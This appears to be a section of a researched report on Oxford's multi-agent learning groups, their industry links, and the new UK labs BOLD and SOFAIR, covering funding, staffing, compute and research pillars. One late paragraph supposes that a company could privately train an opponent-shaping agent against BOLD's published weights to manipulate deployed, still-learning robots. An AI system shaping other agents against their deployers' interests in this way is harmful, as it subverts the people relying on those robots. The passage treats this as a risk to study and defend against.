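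There is more evidence that DeepMind collaborated with Oxford than that it adopted Oxford's methods. DeepMind researchers co-authored Stable Opponent Shaping and Shaper, and Foerster and Rocktäschel both spent time at the company, but neither fact shows that DeepMind used an Oxford method in its own systems. At Microsoft, Rashid's stated interests still included multi-agent systems in 2024, but that isn't evidence that Microsoft uses QMIX.

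### What did Oxford gain and lose?

A company can offer more computing power than most university groups have. This probably helped research on zero-shot coordination, because a cross-play score requires many complete training runs. The main Hanabi comparison in the Other-Play paper used 48 agents. The advantage has since shrunk for games that run entirely on a graphics processor, but it remains large for work that involves training language models.

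Companies also pay for research at the university. Whiteson has received awards from JPMorgan and Google, and Foerster has received awards from JPMorgan and Amazon. On his website, Foerster calls funding a "recurrent pain point at Oxford", especially for overseas students, and suggests that applicants with jobs ask their employers to sponsor a doctorate.

The most likely drawback of a joint post is that the supervisor has less time for students. Foerster described himself as "rather thin stretched" in a note to people who wanted him to examine doctoral theses at other universities, but that isn't evidence that he neglected his own students. WhiRL kept publishing after Whiteson joined Waymo, and he co-authored the independent PPO study in 2020 and JaxMARL in 2023. However, a list of papers doesn't show how much help the students got with them. Measuring the effect would require comparing students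 whose supervisors had joint posts with similar students whose supervisors didn't.

Foerster seems to have been able to publish his FAIR work openly. His website links to public papers and code for both Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning. Conditions at Meta may be changing. Pineau, who had been the public face of its open approach to AI, has left, and Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, also decided to leave, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Two departures don't prove that Meta's policy has changed, but they show why a university might not want its open research to depend on one company. Waymo has a stronger commercial reason for secrecy, since a good model of human drivers is valuable to its rivals.

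### BOLD

The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, or BOLD, is partly an attempt to reproduce the advantages of a company laboratory inside universities. The government announced it and a second laboratory, SOFAIR, on 23 June 2026 in the press release *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*. The two will share up to £60 million over six years. The original plan was for a single laboratory with £40 million, so the average per laboratory has fallen to at most £30 million.

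Only about £8 million of BOLD's £30 million is certain so far. UKRI, the public body that funds the laboratories, is giving each one that amount at first and will release more only after an assessment in autumn 2026.

FLAIR and WhiRL are joining with three groups from UCL and Imperial College London: DARK, AIRL and LASP. Together the five groups have more than 80 researchers. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford*, a recruitment notice written on the laboratory's behalf, says "we have merged our groups", but the old names are still in use. In August 2026 the University of Oxford's page *Zilin Wang* still described Wang as a member of WhiRL.

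Whiteson's role also seems less prominent than the merger might suggest. The University of Oxford's *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research* confirms that he is part of the team, but he is not among the five leaders named in the recruitment notice, who are Foerster, Calinescu, Rocktäschel, Laura Toni and Antoine Cully.

BOLD plans to hire 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students in its first phase. The fellows are meant to be senior researchers who choose their own subjects and help run the laboratory. In its job advertisement, the University of Oxford offers them £65,336 to £84,663 a year, but only for 12 months. That is a short time to start an ambitious project and supervise anybody through it, though BOLD is exploring extensions, according to ELLIS's notice. Public money will pay for at least ten doctoral students, and companies including the lender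 Lendable and the entertainment firm Iconic are funding postgraduate posts.

The notice specifically invites people who left university for a leading AI company and now think it is "time to aim higher". BOLD can't compete for them on money. Rocktäschel's start-up raised more than ten times BOLD's maximum funding over six years. But BOLD can offer freedom to choose a subject and publish the results, and a respectable amount of computing power.

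BOLD has 3 million GPU hours on Isambard, a national supercomputer, for its first year and a half. That equals about 230 GPUs running continuously, or roughly three for each researcher. Three GPUs would be plenty for experiments like those in JaxMARL, but far too few to train a leading language model. BOLD hopes to reach the equivalent of 5,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs with help from government and industry. AMD has signed a memorandum of understanding with the laboratory, and NVIDIA says it will continue its support.

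### Where do multi-agent learning and safety fit?

BOLD's programme has three pillars, which the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* describes:

- *Beyond backpropagation* looks for ways of training AI that need less computing power, memory and energy.
- *Human-centric learning and discovery* trains systems to work with people, for example as "co-scientists" that suggest ideas and test hypotheses.
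- *Embodied learning* is about robots that adapt to the physical world with little data and small onboard computers.

The first pillar departs from most of the Oxford methods, which train networks by backpropagation. Backpropagation has to keep a network's intermediate results in memory until it has passed the error back through them. The groups also have some experience training networks without it. M-FOS could learn to shape opponents with a genetic algorithm, which tries changed copies of a network and keeps those that do well, so it only has to run the networks forwards.

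Multi-agent learning isn't one of the pillars, but it fits most easily under the second, because zero-shot coordination was meant to solve the problem of cooperating with an unfamiliar person. A co-scientist that only answers one researcher's questions might not raise that problem, though. The researchers' interests and publications are better evidence that the subject will survive. Foerster's website listed making multi-agent reinforcement learning work in the real world near the top of his interests, followed by human-AI coordination, and researchers at BOLD have already published the study of how language models coordinate with strangers.

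BOLD also wants "decentralised" AI development, meaning that many people and organisations should be able to help build AI systems. This is different from decentralised execution.

Safety isn't one of BOLD's pillars either, though the announcement says that its systems should operate "safely and effectively" and lists AI safety among Oxford's strengths. The announcement doesn't describe any experiments on harm or attacks. Some safety research could still come from the second pillar, especially if BOLD studies people who want different things from the same system.

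The other plans could make such research more necessary. BOLD wants robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory, which could expose them to opponent shaping. It also plans to publish its model weights, so a self-interested company could privately train a shaper against a copy and then use it on the deployed robots. Publishing the weights would also help defenders, since outsiders could test in advance how the robots behave with unfamiliar partners. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a real robot, but BOLD employs several of the people best placed to find out whether it would work.

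### Wooldridge and SOFAIR

Wooldridge is taking part in the other laboratory, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR). The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* lists him among the lab's leading academic partners, with Yarin Gal, Mark van der Wilk and Michael Bronstein. David Barber of UCL directs the lab, and its doctoral students will be based in London, with long visits to partners such as Oxford.

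SOFAIR aims to design open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware, and to improve on current systems in robust reasoning, explainability and awareness of uncertainty. It is building its own large model as a testbed. The laboratory's aims suit Wooldridge, given his criticisms of language models. Barber lists "agentic AI" among the fields it brings together, and Wooldridge will probably contribute to that, though the announcement doesn't assign him a project or mention game theory or the verification of agents.
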